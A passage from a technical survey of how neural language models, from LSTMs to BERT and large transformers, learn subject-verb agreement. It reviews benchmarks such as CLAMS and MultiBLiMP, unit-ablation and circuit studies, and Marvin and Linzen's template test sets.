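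Trained native speakers then rated sentences from both methods without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 78% of the stricter English sentences grammatical, against 36% of those made with the 2018 method. The figures were 73% and 10% in German, and 87% and 0% in French. The gaps are large, though the samples were small (39 English, 153 German and 30 French sentences, with one or two raters each). The extra errors in the 2018 sentences do not change which verb form is right, since that still depends on the subject, but they could make the structure harder for people and models to recover. The 2018 nonce scores may therefore understate what the LSTMs had learned about agreement.

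Arps and colleagues also summarise work which found that BERT lost more accuracy than people did on nonce sentences. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides.

Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, controlled for the influence of particular words while using ordinary sentences. They hid a noun or pronoun in a treebank sentence and compared the average probability of words with the right grammatical features to the average for words with the wrong ones. A typical item involved 1,468 words instead of two, so no single word's frequency or meaning could decide the outcome. On nearly a million items in 26 languages, covering agreement with verbs, determiners and two kinds of adjective, BERT was right 94.3% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly with the distance between the agreeing words and with the number of distracting nouns. Some items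 were easy because another word revealed the answer, as when a French article shows whether the hidden noun is plural.

### The 2016 sentences again

Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English LSTM on the attractor sentences from 2016. They kept only sentences in which the LSTM's vocabulary included every word between subject and verb, which may have made the set slightly easier. They sampled 2,000 sentences for each of zero, one and two attractors, and used all 1,329 with three and all 347 with four. Because the training text and the test both came from Wikipedia, they also removed 187 test sentences that appeared in the training data. The LSTM did far better than the Google LM, the best next-word model of 2016, and approached the accuracy of the network trained directly on verb number.

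The result refutes Linzen and colleagues' conclusion that next-word training is not enough, at least as a general claim about LSTMs. It also weakens their doubts about LSTMs as models of how children learn language, although 80 million words of Wikipedia are not much like what a child hears.

Other findings from the 2016 study still hold. Training directly on verb number still produced more accurate agreement, and attractors still caused errors. The rerun did not show why the newer LSTM succeeded where the Google LM had failed. Gulordava and colleagues credited careful tuning but left it to later work to identify the decisive difference. Training on text from the same source as the test sentences may also have helped.

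Nonce sentences remove clues from meaning but keep the original word order, so a rule such as "use the number of the first noun" works just as well in them as in ordinary sentences. The results on nonce sentences therefore do not show how the LSTMs chose the correct verb form.

### Do richer word forms help?

English was the hardest of the four languages tested in 2018. Gulordava and colleagues suspected that its few word endings, and its many words that can be either nouns or verbs, made a model less likely to track sentence structure. Their data could not test this well because each language had different constructions.

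Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, compared languages more evenly with a test set called CLAMS. They recreated seven of Marvin and Linzen's English agreement constructions in French, German, Hebrew and Russian, translating the words where possible. They left out NPIs and reflexives, which work too differently across these languages. Fluent speakers with linguistic training wrote a small grammar for each language, which generated every combination of the listed words. The team trained five LSTMs per language on 80 million words of Wikipedia and compared the probabilities of whole sentences. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the constructions and the average over all seven.

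| Construction | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 91 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63 | 74 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 60 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | 55 | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 |
| Average of all seven | 77 | 83 | 90 | 88 | 85 |

The LSTMs had learned basic agreement in every language, but in all except German their accuracy was near chance when an object relative clause separated the subject from its verb. English again had the lowest average accuracy. Without German, the ranking by accuracy exactly matched a ranking by how much grammatical information the languages express in word forms, though this perfect correlation is over only four languages. With German included, the correlation fell to 0.4.

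The correlation with word forms dropped to 0.2 when the researchers capitalised the first word of the test sentences, which had begun with lower-case letters. English accuracy rose by 24 points across subject relative clauses and by 18 across prepositional phrases, and French rose by similar amounts. The average barely changed in German and Russian, and Hebrew has no capitals. "The" with a capital occurs almost only at the start of a sentence, so it marks the next noun as the probable subject. Much of the English disadvantage therefore came from losing this one cue. The size of the gain also suggests that the LSTMs found subjects partly by their position at the start of the sentence.

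Better evidence that word forms matter comes from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), cited by Mueller and colleagues. They changed only the word forms of English, by adding case endings, and found that LSTMs then predicted agreement more accurately.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one LSTM on all five languages together. It had five times as much text as the single-language models but did at least 3 points worse on average in every language, so learning relative clauses in one language did not help with the others. A multilingual version of BERT did well in English but scored only 70% in Hebrew and 65% in Russian on simple agreement. This is partly because the test skipped any item whose verbs were not single entries in the model's vocabulary, which left 20 of the 140 simple Hebrew pairs.

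### German endings and word order

German was the exception in CLAMS. One possible reason is that its articles and relative pronouns show whether a noun is a subject or an object. For example, "the author" is "der Autor" as a subject and "den Autor" as an object. In *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests*, Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues (2020) generated 13,002 German sentences for 14 tests and scored two German versions of BERT on them, a full-size model trained on 16 GB of text and a smaller model trained to imitate it. On sentences with an object relative clause between subject and verb, the full-size model was right 92% of the time and the smaller one 74%.

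One test puts the object first, which English normally doesn't allow, as in "Diese Romane empfahl der Autor" ("The author recommended these novels"). The case of "der Autor" shows that it is the subject. The full-size model scored 97.5% when both nouns were singular, but 68% for a singular subject with a plural object and 73% for the reverse. Always matching the verb to the first noun would have given 0% in both mismatched conditions, so the model was using the case marking most of the time. But the drop of 25 to 30 points shows that the first noun also had a strong influence.

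Both models did worst on sentences with two verbs joined by "und" ("and"), as in "Der Autor redet mit Menschen und lacht" ("The author talks with people and laughs"). The full-size model scored 59% on the longest version of this test. It was right every time with a singular subject, but only 22% or 16% of the time with a plural one, depending on whether the other noun was singular or plural. A program that always chose the singular verb would get similar results.

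The construction itself is probably not the cause, because on a similar one in CLAMS the German LSTMs reached 96% and multilingual BERT reached 100%. Zaczynska and colleagues did not identify the cause, but their unusual scoring method may have contributed. They scored whole sentences with no word hidden, whereas BERT learns by predicting hidden words.

### Agreement in 101 languages

Writing grammars by hand limits how many languages a test can cover. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) returned to treebanks and automated the whole process. Its program finds a subject and its verb or participle, looks up a form of the verb that differs in number, person or gender, and swaps it in to make the ungrammatical sentence. In "L'argent qui devait financer le film n'est jamais arrivé" ("The money that was to finance the film never arrived"), for example, it replaces "arrivé"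 with the feminine "arrivée". The program produced 128,321 pairs in 101 languages.

A swap produces an error only if the language requires agreement. For "The boys walk", Turkish allows both the plural verb in "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar" and the singular verb in "Oğlanlar yürüyor", and the singular is more common. A test that counted the singular as an error would therefore penalise a model for preferring correct Turkish. To avoid this, the program counts how often subject and verb match in the treebank. After a plural subject, the verb is plural 99% of the time in Dutch but only 16% in Turkish. The program discards a type of agreement if the rate is significantly below 90%, but it keeps uncertain cases, and the researchers checked only samples by hand. Scores for the smallest languages, such as Warlpiri with just 12 pairs, are therefore less trustworthy.

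Jumelet and colleagues compared whole-sentence probabilities in 42 large language models. The best two, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. Llama 3 scored 99.0% in English, 98.6% in Russian, 97.7% in Italian and 90.0% in Hebrew. English is no longer the weakest of these four languages, although the sentences differ from the 2018 ones, so the comparison is loose.

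The amount of training text now seems to matter more than the richness of word forms. Llama 3 averaged 97.8% on the most common tenth of the languages on the web and 81.1% on the least common 60%. Goldfish, a set of much smaller models each trained on at most 1 GB of text in one language, averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages it covers, versus Llama 3's 92.6%. In Northern Sami, Goldfish scored 96.9% and Llama 3 71.7%. Like the multilingual LSTM in CLAMS, a large model can do badly in a language that makes up a tiny part of its training text. Further training to turn a model into a chat assistant lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

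The researchers then examined what affected the gap between the two sentences' probabilities. As in 2016, attractors reduced it, but distance between subject and verb did not. Models also divide words into pieces, and a model is more likely to choose wrongly if it divides the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one. This especially affects languages with many endings, since long and rare forms tend to break into more pieces.

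A model that scores well on agreement may handle the rest of a language's grammar less well. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark fairly simple, because even the small Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark for polarity items, six models tested in Icelandic averaged 86.4% on agreement and 66.7% on polarity items, though the polarity set has only 47 pairs.

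### Three noun forms in Georgian

Models can handle some word forms better than others, as tests on Georgian show. Llama 3 scored 96.6% on the Georgian agreement pairs in MultiBLiMP. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, tested the reverse dependency, in which the verb determines the form of the noun. This form, called case, marks the noun's role in the sentence, as "he" and "him" do in English. In Georgian, the case of the subject and object changes with the tense of the verb.

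| Meaning | Georgian | Case of "father" (subject) | Case of "house" (object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Father builds a house" | mama sakhl-s ashenebs | nominative | dative |
| "Father built a house" | mama-m sakhl-i aashena | ergative | nominative |
| "Father has built a house" | mama-s sakhl-i aushenebia | dative | nominative |

Each test item is a set of three forms of the same noun, one for each case, because an ordinary minimal pair would leave one case out. A model is correct only if it gives the right form a higher probability than both wrong ones, so chance is 33%. Gallagher and Heyer collected 370 items by searching a treebank, in seven groups of 50 to 70. The treebank had too few ergative forms, so a native speaker helped them create more. They tested five BERT-type models and two that predict the next word.

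The five BERT-type models could use the whole sentence when scoring the noun. They were right 88.6% of the time when the correct answer was nominative, 48.8% when it was dative and 24.4% when it was ergative. The ergative score is below chance, so the models were systematically choosing another case, which was the nominative in about three-quarters of the ergative errors across the tested models. Multilingual BERT almost always chose the nominative, scoring 92% to 100% on the four groups where that was correct and 8% on the ergative.

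The models scored higher on cases that are more common in the treebank, which contains 11,438 nominatives, 10,034 datives and only 475 ergatives. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though, because datives are nearly as common as nominatives and the models still got half of them wrong. Gallagher and Heyer found no significant link between accuracy and how many pieces a model split the noun into.

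The largest model is a next-word predictor with 1.3 billion parameters and extra training on Georgian, English and Russian. It chose the ergative correctly 84% of the time when scored on whole sentences. At least that model can therefore learn this rare case, although the models' training text may have included treebank sentences.

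## How a recurrent network carries number from subject to verb

The English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues usually chose the right verb even when attractors came before it. It could have tracked which noun was the subject, or used a shortcut such as copying the number of the first noun. Researchers can get further evidence by following the network's internal values from word to word and deleting some of them to see whether the choice of verb changes.

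In 2016, Linzen and colleagues took a first look at how a recurrent network does this. Their number-prediction network had 50 units, each holding a value that changes with every word. They plotted these values for sentence beginnings that differ in a single word, such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb should agree with "toys" in the first but with "boy" in the second, where it belongs to the relative clause. The network correctly predicted the verb's number for all 40 beginnings with "of" and 37 of the 40 with "that". One unit followed this pattern closely, holding the first noun's number throughout an "of" phrase but resetting at "that" and switching to the second noun's number.

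The effect of the reset wore off in longer clauses. In "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the next verb should still agree with "man". The network's prediction was correct at first but drifted back to plural as the clause went on, and the unit gradually lost the information that the network was inside a clause. This fits Linzen and Leonard's later finding that longer relative clauses cause more errors on the clause's own verb. Another unit kept a stable record of being inside the clause, so the network made the error even though some of the relevant information was still present. However, Linzen and colleagues only observed the units, and a unit can track the subject's number without influencing the verb.

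### How gates can store "plural"

Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell, C, and three gates with values between 0 and 1, which the network recalculates at every word:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(Cₜ)

The forget gate, f, sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps. A value of 1 keeps everything, despite the gate's name. The input gate, i, sets how much of the new candidate value, C̃, enters the cell. The function tanh squeezes the cell's content into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate, o, sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network as the output h.

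Suppose a unit represents plural as a positive number and singular as a negative number. This table shows invented values for an ideal unit as the network processes "The boys near the car greet".

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell afterwards | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boys" | 0 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| "near" | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
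| "car" | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 1 |

After "car", the unit's output is tanh(0.9), or about 0.72, which raises the probability of "greet" and lowers that of "greets". If the gates had the same settings at "car" as at "boys", the cell would contain −0.9 and the network would favour "greets". The network can store the number easily, but setting the gates is difficult because the input gate must open for "boys" and stay shut for "car". To do this, the network needs some signal that "car" is inside a phrase that modifies the subject.

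### Removing units one at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found units that work almost exactly like this in Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, which has 1,300 units in two layers. They tested the network on seven sentence patterns. The simplest was "The boy greets the guy". Others added adverbs, as in "The boy openly and deliberately greets the guy", or a phrase with a second noun, as in "The boy near the car greets the guy". The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They left out relative clauses, whose own verbs would add a second agreement.

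They then removed each of the 1,300 units in turn, by fixing its activation at zero, and repeated the tests. Only two units, 776 and 988, had an unusually large effect. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10 points.

| Sentence beginning | Full network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the car" | 99.2 | – | – |
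| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| "The boys near the cars" | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| "The boy near the cars kindly" | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| "The boys near the car kindly" | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
| Wikipedia sentences from 2016 | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. In sentences with an attractor, removing the relevant unit usually brought accuracy close to chance. Removing unit 988 had no comparable effect on the Wikipedia sentences, so testing only on that mix of natural sentences would not have revealed its role.

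The gates of both units followed the ideal pattern, except that the input gate was still partly open at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may help with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

### A second mechanism for short dependencies

Removing either unit did not harm agreement when the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two adverbs, so other units must also carry number. To find out how, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words in sentences with an attractor. The classifier was accurate for a few words, but at the attractor it predicted the opposite number, because these other units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

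Ten units in the second layer behaved this way. Removing them lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units. The network therefore had a short-distance mechanism that tracked the number of the latest noun and a long-distance one that stored the number of the subject. The two long-distance units almost always had the right number, even when the network predicted the wrong verb form. Attraction errors may therefore occur when the short-distance units outweigh the long-distance ones, but the researchers did not test this.

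To find the signal that controls the gates, they also trained a regression model to predict, from the network's activity, how many phrases were still incomplete at each word. The model explained 85% of the variation, and a small group of units contributed most. Removing those units significantly lowered accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor. The effect was borderline for a plural subject and a singular attractor (p = 0.052).

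One member of the group, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between, and its activity then dropped sharply. Its connections to the two number units were 7 to 16 standard deviations stronger than average, and they pushed the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. In effect, unit 1150 makes the number units hold their stored values until the subject's verb arrives. The evidence for this role comes from the unit's activity and connections, since removing it alone did not have an exceptional effect.

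Lakretz and colleagues concluded that superficial heuristics cannot fully explain the network's agreement. However, the subject is also the first noun in all seven patterns, so a unit that stored the first noun's number until the main verb would behave the same way. The best evidence against this explanation comes from their next study, in which a number unit cleared its memory after the main verb and then stored the number of a second subject.

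### Two subjects at once

If only a few units can hold a number over a long dependency, the network should fail when it has to hold two numbers at once. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network must hold the number of "son" until "avoids" while also holding the number of "girl" until "loves". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used Italian because the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues handled nested sentences better than the English one.

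They first tested whether the mechanism was specific to one network or language, using the original Italian network and 19 others that they trained from different random starting weights. In sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing the two most important units lowered accuracy to chance on average. Removing more units lowered it to about 10%, so without these units the networks chose the singular by default. A similarly small set of units carried grammatical gender.

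They then compared four sentence structures, with 4,096 sentences for each. In two structures, the second subject appears only after the first verb, so the network can finish one dependency before starting the next. In the other two, one dependency is inside the other. The results below are for the original Italian network on sentences whose two subjects differ in number, although not all the translated examples show the difference.

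| Structure | Example in English | Main verb (agrees with the first subject) | Embedded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other, short | "The son says that the boy loves" | not tested | almost no errors |
| One after the other, long | "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows" | not tested | almost no errors |
| Nested, short | "The son that the boy observes avoids" | above chance | above chance, but many errors |
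| Nested, long | "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids" | above chance | below chance |

As predicted, the network failed only when both dependencies were long and one was inside the other, and it failed on the shorter, inner one. Its accuracy there was below chance because it usually gave the embedded verb the number of the first subject, which the long-distance units were still storing. Italian speakers also found the embedded verb harder, but they stayed above chance.

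A test score could have revealed the failure, but it was knowledge of the units that told the researchers where to look for it.

Sentences like these are rare in ordinary text, which might explain the limit. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues tested this in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) by training recurrent networks on invented languages, controlling how often clauses were nested and how many filler words separated nouns and verbs. With more nesting in the training text, LSTMs handled deeper sentences, and in one network a single unit carried the numbers of three nested subjects at once. The networks also generalised to longer dependencies than those in their training text. But none of the six types of recurrent network generalised systematically to deeper nesting, including types with an extra memory designed for nested structures.

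### Agreement inside transformers

Transformers have no running memory to fill up, but early ones had trouble with the same construction. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The largest was almost perfect on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are". When three words were added, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", all four chose "hold" more often than "holds".

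A limit on how many grammatical numbers the models can hold may explain some of these errors, but a general preference for the plural form probably contributed too, since all the models made more errors with singular subjects. The transformers fell below chance only when a singular embedded subject came between two plural nouns, whereas the LSTM also failed when a plural embedded subject came between two singular nouns.

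More recent work examines the mechanism directly. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1B, an open transformer with saved copies from throughout its training. They looked for its agreement circuit, meaning the parts that carry number from subject to verb, in pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the model's preference as the gap between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, which averaged 3.48 in favour of the correct one. Two interventions then tested a candidate circuit:

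- **Necessity.** The researchers replaced the circuit's activations with their average values, which removes information about this particular subject. The gap shrank from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit accounted for (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%, of the preference.
- **Sufficiency.** They replaced the activations with those from the sentence with the opposite subject. A complete reversal would have moved the gap from +3.48 to −3.48. It moved to −2.29, or 83% of the way.

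The circuit behind these figures has 18 neurons and one attention head, which is one of several attention operations that a layer runs in parallel. Ten neurons act at the subject and respond mainly to plurals. The head, in layer 13, copies the subject's number to the position just before the verb, and eight later neurons adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. As in the LSTM, a few components account for most of the agreement behavior, but attention, rather than a memory cell, carries the number across the words between subject and verb.

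The same circuit worked across subject relative clauses (86% necessity and 89% sufficiency), across object relative clauses (76% and 80%) and in 80 sentences from Wikipedia (73% and 82%). These tests do not show whether the model can hold two numbers at once, because the relative clauses had past-tense verbs, as in "The guard that the doctor liked", which have the same form after singular and plural subjects.

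The circuit also changed during training in ways that the model's accuracy did not reflect. Accuracy was 99.0% after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried the number, but by step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important. Two copies of a model saved at different points in training can thus have similar scores but compute their answers differently.

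Yao and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. They chose some of the neurons by hand, one of the layer-15 heads still carries part of the signal, and the circuit failed in sentences with an adverb just before the verb. They also studied only English.

Intervention is essential because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on agreement sentences with attractors. A classifier could read information about sentence structure from the model's internal values, but the model did not need that information to choose the verb. It did need one attention link from the verb's position to the subject. Blocking that link made accuracy collapse in three training runs, but in another the information also travelled through an earlier layer.

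Larger models vary too. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs, they removed the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy on new pairs from the same set fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they removed a random 1% of units. The average fall was 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in DeepSeek, so the method was much better at finding important units in some models than in others.

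Different kinds of agreement also shared units. The overlap was 15% to 23% among subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") and the agreement of reflexive pronouns with their antecedents, but only 6% to 8% between these and other kinds of grammatical contrast.

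## Short and long dependencies in constructed sentences: Marvin and Linzen (2018)

Lakretz and colleagues found the number units using sentences like "The boy near the car greets the guy", which they built from a few fixed patterns. Marvin and Linzen had already built their test set this way. Sentences in earlier tests came from Wikipedia or treebanks, where difficult constructions are rare. An automatic parser can search a large corpus for these constructions, but it makes more mistakes on complicated sentences, which are the ones the tests require. Treebanks checked by hand avoid those mistakes but are small, and Gulordava and colleagues found only 41 suitable English sentences in theirs. Natural sentences also differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a model fails on one but not another.

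### How the templates work

A template is a small grammar that lists the slots in a sentence and the words that can fill each slot. The template for simple agreement is:

- simple agreement → D MS MV
- D → the
- MS → author, pilot, surgeon, …
- MV → laughs, smiles, …

D is the determiner, MS the main subject and MV the main verb. A program fills the slots in every possible combination and pairs each sentence with a copy that has the wrong verb form. The word lists contain ten animate subjects and seven predicates ("laugh", "swim", "smile", and "be" with "tall", "old", "young" or "short"). In singular and plural, that makes 10 × 7 × 2 = 140 pairs. Longer templates produce many more. The one for subject relative clauses ("The officers that love the skater smile") combines ten main subjects, ten nouns and four verbs inside the clause, seven main predicates and four combinations of singular and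 plural. That makes 11,200 pairs from very few words.

Marvin and Linzen wrote separate templates for animate and inanimate subjects to avoid sentences like "The apple laughs". Their test sentences fall between ordinary text and the nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues. They are plausible, but since authors, pilots and security guards can all laugh, meaning gives little help in finding the verb's subject.

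The paper describes its dataset as about 350,000 sentence pairs, but its results table lists about 337,000 individual sentences. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) counts 152,300 pairs for agreement and reflexive pronouns, exactly half the number of sentences the table lists for those two categories. About 126,000 of these pairs test agreement. Each of the 10,824 NPI items has three versions.

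### Three models and ten conditions

Marvin and Linzen trained three models on the English Wikipedia text that Gulordava and colleagues had assembled. The first was a 5-gram model, and the second was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained with the same settings that Gulordava and colleagues had used.

The third model was an LSTM that learned a second task alongside next-word prediction, an approach that Enguehard and colleagues had already tried. The second task was to label each word with its category in Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), a theory in which a word's category specifies what the word combines with. "Smiles", for example, has the category S\NP because it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) to its left. "Love" in "love the skater" has the category (S\NP)/NP because it must first combine with an object to its right. These categories, known as supertags, are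 so detailed that the sequence of supertags for a sentence leaves few possible ways to parse it. The labels came from CCGbank, a collection of sentences with CCG analyses, and the two tasks had equal weight in training. Marvin and Linzen added the second task only to push the network towards representing sentence structure, which it could then use to predict words.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, for each of the ten agreement conditions. A sentential complement is a clause that is the object of a verb such as "knew". Coordination here means two verbs joined by "and".

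| Condition | Example | Pairs | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs/*laugh | 140 | 79 | 94 | 100 |
| In a sentential complement | The bankers knew the officer smiles/*smile | 1,680 | 79 | 99 | 93 |
| Short coordination | The senator smiles and laughs/*laugh | 840 | 51 | 90 | 90 |
| Long coordination | The manager writes in a journal every day and likes/*like … | 400 | 50 | 61 | 81 |
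| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/*smile | 22,400 | 50 | 57 | 69 |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile/*smiles | 11,200 | 50 | 56 | 74 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/*swim | 22,400 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents love swims/*swim | 22,400 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
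| In an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/*loves swims | 22,400 | 50 | 84 | 89 |
| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents love/*loves swims | 22,400 | 50 | 71 | 81 |

The 5-gram model made some errors even on simple agreement, because some subject-verb combinations never occur in the training text. For those, it used the frequency of single words and picked the more common verb form. It performed at chance in the other eight conditions, so counts of neighbouring words do not help with them.

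The LSTM was nearly perfect in sentential complements, where the first noun is not the subject of the tested verb, so it was not simply agreeing with the first noun. Its accuracy fell sharply when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. Learning supertags raised accuracy by 20 points in long coordination, 18 across subject relative clauses, 12 across prepositional phrases and only 7 across object relative clauses. It did not help when object relative clauses lacked "that", and it lowered accuracy by 6 points in sentential complements. People scored between 82% and 88% on the five long conditions, well above both networks in most of them.

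The models ranked in much the same order on perplexity as on the agreement tests, with 157.5 for the 5-gram model, 78.65 for the LSTM and 61.10 for the LSTM with supertags. Marvin and Linzen had hoped to show that the two measures can diverge, but they expected this result because each model had richer information than the one before.

### What an average of 50% hides

The LSTM's scores for each combination of singular and plural nouns show that it was not guessing on object relative clauses, despite its overall accuracy of 50%. The table gives its accuracy on sentences with animate subjects.

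| Subject | Other noun | Across a prepositional phrase | Across a subject relative clause | Across an object relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Singular | Plural | 8% | 5% | 51% |
| Plural | Singular | 33% | 30% | 18% |
| Plural | Plural | 98% or more | 100% | 50% |

The last column can be used to work out how often the LSTM chose a singular main verb. When the noun inside the object relative clause was singular, it did so 83% of the time after a singular subject and 82% after a plural one. When that noun was plural, it did so 51% and 50% of the time. Whether the subject was singular or plural therefore made almost no difference. The LSTM's choice depended on the noun in the relative clause and on a general preference for singular verbs, which gives an average accuracy of about 50% on a balanced test.

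When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the LSTM mostly made the verb agree with the nearest noun. After a singular subject and a plural noun, as in "The author next to the security guards", it chose the right verb only 8% of the time. When the second noun was also singular ("security guard"), it was right 85% of the time. Both sentences have the same number of words, so the 77-point gap must come from interference by the second noun.

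By the same calculation, training with supertags raised the effect of the subject's number on verb choice across a prepositional phrase from 18 points to 39. The supertag-trained network chose the singular verb 91% of the time when both nouns were singular and 52% when only the subject was plural. Across an object relative clause, the effect was just 13 points. That figure uses the 36% accuracy that the paper's supplement gives for plural subjects with a singular noun in the clause. The main text gives 53%, but only the lower figure fits the reported average of 57%.

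The bias reversed inside object relative clauses. Without "that", as in "The movie the security guard likes", the LSTM was right 91% to 98% of the time when the subject of the tested verb was plural and 42% to 51% when it was singular. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the network had learned to predict a plural verb after two nouns, which works for phrases like "the author and the pilot".

### Why the 2018 treebank scores were higher

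Gulordava and colleagues had reported that their English LSTMs were 81% accurate on treebank sentences and 74% accurate on nonce versions. Marvin and Linzen got scores of 50% to 57% from a network with the same training text and similar settings. They think these scores were lower because their sentences were harder than those in a small treebank.

Goldberg's counts support them. Of the 383 English nonce pairs that Goldberg used from that set, 311 had no attractor, 63 had one and 9 had two. In the templates with a prepositional phrase or relative clause, half of all items have a second noun of the opposite number by design. Suppose the prepositional-phrase items were mixed in the treebank's proportions, with 81% matching nouns and 19% mismatching ones. The LSTM of Marvin and Linzen averaged about 92% on the first kind and 20% on the second, so it would score

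0.81 × 92% + 0.19 × 20% ≈ 78%

without any change to the network. The comparison is rough, since many treebank sentences have no second noun at all, but it shows how much an overall score depends on the share of attractors. The switch from one-prefix to full-sentence scoring matters less here, because the two sentences in a pair differ in only one word.

The share of attractors does not explain everything. The English network of Gulordava and colleagues was right 87% of the time after "The boy near the cars", while Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored 8% on sentences with very similar beginnings. One likely cause of this gap is that the template sentences begin with a lower-case letter, which also lowered the English scores of Mueller and colleagues.

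### Short-range and long-range conditions

Later researchers used the templates to compare new kinds of network. *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ON-LSTM, whose memory cells have a fixed order. Erasing a cell also erases every cell ranked below it, so high-ranking cells can keep information about the whole sentence, such as the number of the main subject, while low-ranking cells store information about the current phrase. An ordinary LSTM has to learn this division of labour during training.

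A function called cumax enforces the order. It turns a list of scores, z, into probabilities that add up to 1 (the softmax function), then takes the running total:

cumax(z)ₖ = softmax(z)₁ + softmax(z)₂ + … + softmax(z)ₖ

The ON-LSTM's master forget gate is a running total of probabilities over groups of cells, ordered from lowest to highest rank. If the probabilities for four groups are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the gate values are 0.1, 0.9, 1 and 1, so the lowest group loses most of its content and the two highest groups keep everything. Because a running total never falls, a higher group always keeps at least as large a share of its content as a lower one. At the end of a relative clause, the network should erase the low groups and keep the main subject's number in the high ones. A master input gate, calculated as 1 − cumax, controls how far up the order a new word is written. Where the two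 master gates overlap, the ordinary LSTM gates make finer adjustments.

Shen and colleagues trained the ON-LSTM and an ordinary LSTM, each with two layers of 650 units, on 90 million words of Wikipedia. They sorted the conditions into short and long, depending on whether an unrelated phrase or clause separates the two words. The table adds the number of words between subject and verb in the example sentences above, and the position of any other noun that varies between singular and plural.

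| Group | Condition | Words between | Other noun | ON-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | 0 | none | 99 | 100 |
| Short | In a sentential complement | 0 | before the subject | 95 | 98 |
| Short | Short coordination | 2 | none | 89 | 92 |
| Short | In an object relative clause | 0 | before the subject | 84 | 88 |
| Short | The same without "that" | 0 | before the subject | 78 | 81 |
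| Long | Long coordination | 7 | none | 74 | 74 |
| Long | Across a prepositional phrase | 3 | in between | 67 | 68 |
| Long | Across a subject relative clause | 4 | in between | 66 | 60 |
| Long | Across an object relative clause | 4 | in between | 57 | 52 |
| Long | The same without "that" | 3 | in between | 54 | 51 |

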